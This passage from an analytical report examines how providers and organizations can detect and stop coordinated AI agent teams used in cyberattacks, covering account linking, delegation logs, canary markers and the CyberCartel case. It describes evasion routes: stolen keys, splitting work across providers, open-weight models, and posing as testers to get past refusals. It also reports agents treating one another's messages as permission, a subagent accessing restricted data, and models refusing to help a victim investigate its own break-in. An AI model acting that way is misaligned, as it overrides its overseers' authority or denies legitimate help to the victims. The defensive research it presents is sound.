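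Timing can be much more useful when one program sends requests through many accounts. Khilar (2026) studied this for model extraction in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, using only the times when requests arrived and answers finished. Suppose a campaign has 40 accounts but its software can handle only eight requests at once. The number of active accounts stays close to eight because another account usually becomes active when one finishes. If the accounts belonged to 40 unrelated people, that number would vary much more.

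Khilar measures this with a ratio R, which divides the variance of the total number of active requests by the sum of the variances for the individual accounts. Suppose each of 40 accounts is active 20% of the time and has at most one request running. The variance for each is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the sum is 6.4. If the accounts belong to unrelated users, the variance of the total is also about 6.4, and R is about 1. If exactly eight accounts are active at any moment, the total never varies and R is 0.

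Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method ranked the rest with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes, for several common ways of distributing requests. One test used a live system with 742 accounts, and others used records of real traffic with 1,611 to 3,069 accounts. Searches of the real traffic that started without confirmed accounts failed to find the test campaigns Khilar had hidden there. These results support using one reliable alarm to begin an investigation and a broader method to extend it.

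A highly ranked account may still be innocent. With an AUC of 0.92 among 3,000 accounts, about 240 innocent accounts would rank above a typical account from the campaign. With an AUC of 0.99, about 30 would.

Providers may already have better methods than these. Khilar notes that providers mention tools for finding coordinated accounts but have not explained how the tools work. Even a method that linked accounts perfectly would show only that they share software. A legitimate company that spreads one job over several of its own accounts can produce the same pattern, so investigators still have to examine what the accounts were doing.

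## What cross-agent oversight requires

Monitoring several agents as a group is useful only if the overseer can gather the evidence and act on the result. The overseer needs a way to tell which agents belong to the same team, records of who delegated each task, authority to stop the whole team, and evidence from more than one organization. A company that runs its own agents can arrange most of this itself. This is harder for a model provider, because its customers run the agents and may also use other companies' models.

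### Telling which agents belong together

An overseer can link agents through their account, payment details, device or task.

| Identity | What it can connect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Sessions under one login or API key | The attacker uses several accounts or a stolen key |
| Payment | Accounts that share a card or billing address | With a stolen key, the bill goes to the victim |
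| Device | Accounts that connect from the same computer or network | Strangers can share an office or university network |
| Task | Agents that work on parts of one job | The agents' software must issue an identifier and pass it on |

Providers need account and payment records for billing, so using them for oversight adds little cost. Other online businesses have long used similar links against fraud. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes methods that use lasting identities, networks of relationships, content and timing, for example to find groups of fake reviewers.

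Stolen keys make both account and payment links less reliable. To find an intruder such as GTG-50029, a provider has to look for signs of a second user in one account, which might include an unfamiliar device or an abrupt change in the kind of work.

Identifying the agent itself is harder than identifying a person. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, explains that people prove who they are with a physical trait, a device they own or a secret they know. All of these are tied to one person, who persists between sessions and is hard to copy. Agents have no equivalent, so it makes more sense to identify which person or organization is responsible for an agent and what task it is doing.

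That information is easily lost when a request passes through several systems. With a common method called mutual TLS, two computers prove their identities to each other before exchanging data. But if an orchestrator calls a gateway, and the gateway calls a database, the database can verify only the gateway. The orchestrator's identity doesn't reach the database unless another mechanism carries it there.

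### Records of delegation

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, propose a record that shows which delegation each agent was acting under. They define a delegation as a lasting authorization that a person or service gives to an agent. Ordinary logs record what each agent did but not the delegation it was acting under.

In one example, an agent performs three actions in a document store and two in a chat program within a short time. Each action has a different trace, an identifier shared by actions that triggered one another. The actions look like one job when grouped by time, two when grouped by program, and five when grouped by trace.

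Mishra and Sharad prove that such logs cannot settle the question in general. If a log has no field for the delegation, an action can belong to either of two jobs without any change to the log. Six actions split between two jobs, with at least one action in each, allow 62 possible assignments:

2⁶ − 2 = 62

One of their shorter illustrations fails, because its two supposedly different groupings turn out to be identical, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

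Their solution is a common information model, a standard format for recording what agents do in different tools. Every record must contain the time, an event number, the delegation, the person behind it, the agent, the tool and the type of action. Optional fields include the parent delegation (the one that gave rise to the current one) and a label for how sensitive the material is.

A gateway between the agents and their tools writes these records. It issues the delegation identifiers itself and ties them to an authenticated person or service, so an agent can't simply claim to be working for someone else. If an action arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it unbound, so investigators can tell an unauthorized action from a missing record.

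Mishra and Sharad's examples of threats include a descendant agent, meaning a subagent or a subagent's subagent, that gains access to restricted material. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarize the quarter's sales. The gateway issues delegation D0. The agent starts a subagent under D1, and that subagent starts another under D2.

| Event | Delegation | Parent | Action | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
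| 1 | D0 | None | The main agent reads a sales spreadsheet | Internal |
| 2 | D1 | D0 | The subagent searches customer records | Confidential |
| 3 | D2 | D1 | The subagent's subagent reads a table of employees' pay | Restricted |
| 4 | D0 | None | The main agent writes a memo | Internal |

An investigator can find the problem in four steps:

1. Look for delegations whose parent is D0. This finds D1.
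2. Look for delegations whose parent is D1. This finds D2, so the descendants of D0 are D1 and D2.
3. Among the descendants' events, select any that read, shared, exported or uploaded restricted material. Only event 3 qualifies.
4. Follow the parents back from D2 to D1 to D0, which identifies the employee's original request.

A search for D0 alone would return events 1 and 4 but miss the pay table. A search by trace could also miss it, because subagents often run in separate software with their own traces.

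The alert doesn't prove misconduct. The subagent may have had a good reason to read the table, or a planted instruction may have misled it. The records omit prompts and file contents, so an investigator has to look elsewhere for the reason. The search also depends on two optional fields, the parent delegation and the sensitivity label, so an organization that kept only the seven required fields could not run it.

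The records themselves are cheap. In a small test, they added 247 bytes to each event, and the extra delay was under 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of tool calls. Mishra and Sharad's simulations covered 200,000 to 2 million delegations a day, with 20 to 500 events each. The additional storage would be about 1 gigabyte a day at the low end and 247 gigabytes at the high end:

2,000,000 × 500 × 247 bytes = 247 gigabytes

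Connecting every tool to the gateway and labeling every sensitive file would probably cost more.

In the simulations, grouping events by trace recovered only 6% of a typical delegation's events in one workflow and 4% in another. The new format recovered every event that passed through the gateway, but this was guaranteed because the gateway had already written the delegation into each record. The simulations show how poorly grouping by trace can perform, but they provide less evidence about how well the new format would work in a real company, where some tools may bypass the gateway.

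The larger limitation is that attackers have no reason to install a gateway. Delegation records suit companies that oversee their own agents, including AI developers and penetration-testing firms. OpenAI's agents, for example, treated one another's messages as permission, and a gateway could have shown that no person had approved the task. When a customer runs the team, the provider receives only the identifiers the customer's software is configured to send.

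### Authority to stop a whole team

Mishra and Sharad's gateway records actions but does not block them, so a separate overseer must be able to stop a team. Stopping one subagent may achieve little, because the orchestrator can give the same task to another. The overseer may also have to stop the orchestrator and any scheduled jobs, revoke the team's passwords and keys, and clear its shared storage. Delegation records help by listing the agents that descend from the original task.

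Inside one company, a manager or security team can hold this authority if someone is available at any hour. OpenAI adopted round-the-clock alerts only after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A provider can suspend its customers' accounts, but it can't shut down an orchestrator running on a customer's own computer.

A provider also has to decide when to act. If it bans accounts one at a time, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, the attackers may notice and move their work, but waiting until it has identified the whole team lets the attack continue.

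Wrongly stopping a team interrupts honest work. In the larger traffic test described earlier, at most 19% of the cross-account monitor's flags would have been correct at the setting that caught 85% of campaigns. Suppose that wrongly pausing a customer's agents costs C, and that pausing a real attack prevents harm worth H. The provider should pause every flagged team only if:

0.19 × H > 0.81 × C

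A pause is justified only if stopping a real attack prevents at least 4.3 times as much harm as a mistaken pause costs. If a mistaken pause costs $1,000, stopping a real attack has to prevent at least about $4,300 of harm. A short pause meets this condition much more easily than a permanent ban, because a mistaken ban costs an honest customer far more. It therefore makes sense to pause first and ban only after an investigation.

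### The CyberCartel case

None of this lets a provider see or stop the parts of a team that run elsewhere. A case from October 2026 involved models from three companies. *CARLIY0S*, a report by Straiker, which sells security products for AI agents, describes an attack system built by CyberCartel, a criminal group that has targeted Latin American financial institutions for more than a decade. The system combined Claude, xAI's Grok and Moonshot AI's Kimi with the open-source framework PentAGI.

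*CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks* (Smith, 2026) reports that the group made a security mistake that exposed its working files. One Claude agent acted as commander inside Cursor, a coding tool, and delegated work to four others. One mapped the target, another wrote attack code, and a third suggested less obvious routes. The fourth weighed their proposals and made the decision. Five Grok agents analyzed the data the system collected.

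Each organization could have observed only part of this:

| Organization | What its records could contain | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests from the commander and the four Claude roles | Grok's work and most effects on the targets |
| xAI | The collected data that Grok analyzed | Most of the planning |
| A targeted bank | Logins, commands and downloads on its own systems | The models involved and the other targets |
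| Straiker | Scripts, settings, attack reports and stolen data | Whether each attack succeeded |

Anthropic probably had the fullest view of the planning, but its records may also have been split across different accounts, because the commander worked through Cursor while the other Claude agents used Anthropic's API.

The operators presented their requests as authorized tests or academic work. When some models refused, the system used attack code the group had already prepared. Smith reports that Anthropic blocked the group's access to Claude after Straiker shared its findings, while xAI was still investigating. A single provider's refusal or ban therefore removes only part of such a system. Some Kimi models have public weights, so an attacker could keep running those without any provider's permission.

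Most of the coverage repeats findings from Straiker, which profits from concern about AI agents. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* claims thefts from over 400 institutions, but 400 is the number of targets, as The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* also reports. Straiker has not disclosed how many of them the group breached, and it did not verify the outcome for any individual target.

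Straiker's snapshot of the stolen-credential database contained 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers. The company rejects the idea that the files were a decoy, because they included more than 270 detailed reports on real organizations. Anthropic's ban provides some outside support for the claim that the group misused Claude, but it doesn't confirm how well the attacks worked. Straiker did not test whether four agents did better than one.

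### Connecting a victim's evidence to a provider's

CyberCartel's files came to light by luck, but investigators could also deliberately connect an attack to a provider's records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the gap between what victims and providers know. A victim such as Hugging Face can observe what an agent does but not which account pays for its model, while the provider knows the account but can't observe the agent's actions outside its service.

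Their method has four steps:

1. An authorized investigator places a distinctive marker, called a canary, in material that the agent is likely to read. It could be an unusual reference code on a web page.
2. The investigator records when the agent reads it.
3. The investigator sends the marker and the time to each participating provider.
4. Each provider searches its own logs from around that time and identifies any matching session and account.

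The time makes the search much smaller. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, spread evenly, and each lasts 10 minutes. The number active at some point during a two-minute window is:

1,000,000 × (10 + 2) / 1,440 ≈ 8,333

An exact code can disappear in ordinary processing, for example if the agent's software summarizes the page before the model reads it. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, which are properties such as a page's subject, layout and style. They choose properties that the agent needs for its work, so an attacker who removes them also makes the agent less useful.

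Many innocent sessions share any one of these properties, so the provider looks for a combination. Suppose the investigator uses five properties, each of which the provider's software detects in 10% of ordinary sessions and in 90% of cases where the investigator planted it. If the detections are independent, the provider can expect these results among the 8,333 sessions:

| Properties the provider requires | Innocent sessions that match | Chance of finding the agent's session |
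|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 71 | 99% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 4 | 92% |
| All 5 | 0.1 | 59% |

Chocron and colleagues report that exact codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them, and that semantic canaries withstood deliberate rewriting. But their hacking test was small, using 15 custom web challenges and 300 unmarked sessions to check for false matches. Even if none of the 300 had matched, the true false-match rate could have been as high as about 1%, which would mean 83 innocent sessions falsely matched in the example above.

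The same marker could also link agents that divide an operation among themselves. If it appeared in sessions under three accounts, or in two providers' logs, investigators would have a reason to connect those sessions without exchanging whole conversations. But the method works only if the providers cooperate and the investigator can predict what the agents will read. It can't trace a model that attackers run on their own machines.

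The target's network logs are still useful in that case, because they can show which passwords the intruder used and which machines they reached, in what order. Internet addresses may be less informative. For example, CyberCartel's traffic appeared to come from ordinary connections in Mexico.

If an agent runs on one of the target's computers, the logs may also show the computer contacting a model provider. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a detector for unapproved agents in companies, such a connection proves only that a program uses a model. An ordinary chatbot makes the same kind of connection. The detector therefore also checks whether the program acts on the machine, for example by running commands or controlling a browser.

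The fullest record of an operation may be on the attacker's computer. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* notes that applications such as Claude Code leave logs of users' prompts on the machines where they run. Investigators who obtain such a machine may be able to read the instructions given to agents from several providers. They usually obtain one through a seizure or an attacker's mistake, so this evidence often arrives after the damage is done.

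### What companies and governments share

Organizations already share some information. Anthropic says it shared intelligence about its September 2026 cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It also published indicators of compromise, which are traces such as malicious web addresses and malware fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own systems.

These indicators are more useful to targets than to other model providers, whose logs mainly contain prompts and responses. Another provider would benefit more from the instructions an orchestrator gave its subagents, the times of its requests or a warning about stolen keys. Indicators also go out of date quickly when agents rebuild malware as soon as security products detect it.

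In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others issued an open letter urging governments and technology companies to act on the growing threat of AI cyberattacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). The letter shows broad agreement that the problem is urgent, but a provider still needs a working arrangement with a rival before it can check the rival's evidence against its own.

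Governments could help by combining reports from many victims and using legal powers to obtain account records from several providers. Less is public about what they give companies in return. A provider that reports an account but never learns what the authorities found can't use those findings to correct the links it has drawn between accounts.

### Privacy and false links

Linking conversations is more intrusive than checking them one at a time. A person might ask a chatbot about an illness in one session, a legal dispute in another and a job application in a third. Together, these could reveal much more than the person meant to tell anyone. Governments could also misuse the links to identify critics. Anthropic's September report describes people who tried to use Claude to build systems for monitoring dissidents, so there is demand for such profiles.

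Overseers can limit their intrusion on privacy. Mishra and Sharad's records leave out prompts and documents. Chocron and colleagues' method runs the search inside the provider, which accepts a limited number of requests, only from approved investigators, and records each one. An overseer could also wait to examine individual accounts until it has established that something unusual has happened across a group, as *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation* does.

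These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. A record that someone repeatedly opened a particular medical file can be revealing even without the file's contents. Chocron and colleagues' method also requires providers to keep the text customers send, linked to their accounts, for long enough to search it. That stored text is a target for thieves and improper government requests. Because the provider keeps each search secret from the customer, an innocent person may never get to object.

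False links can spread, too. Suppose each account has three false links to other accounts, with no overlap. An investigator who starts from one attacker and follows every link for three steps would reach 39 innocent accounts:

3 + 9 + 27 = 39

Providers can require stronger evidence at each step, have a person review the links, and let customers appeal. If someone has stolen a customer's key, the provider can cancel the key instead of banning the customer. But careful review takes time, and a fast intruder may need only a few hours. A brief pause can give reviewers time, but it disrupts the customer's work even if the link is false.

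### Authorized testers and verified access

Penetration testers already look much like attackers to a monitor. Linking a tester's sessions makes them look even more alike, because the combined record shows someone mapping a network, finding a weakness and breaking in.

Providers have mainly responded with verified access for security professionals, such as the Anthropic program mentioned earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its cybersecurity program, and offered approved users a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as a model for red teaming, or simulated attacks, with stricter protections against misuse and more caution about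 users' intentions.

Verification gives a cross-agent monitor useful context, but it can't establish that a target has agreed to a test. CyberCartel operated behind a front company called Hexagon Security Labs Mexico, so a provider has to check more than a company's name and stated business. Even a genuine professional record isn't conclusive. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reported flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

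Verified access can also exclude honest people. Independent researchers may lack the paperwork of an established firm, and attack victims may not have time to apply. The commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in were Claude Opus and Fable, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post drafted with Claude. Emergency access for victims would help, but attackers could pose as victims, as they already pose as testers.

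A provider could get better evidence by asking the target's owner to confirm each test, including its dates and the systems it covers. It could then compare a team's combined activity with what the owner allowed. But testers would have to name their clients to the provider, and some clients may not want an AI company to know which of their systems are being tested.
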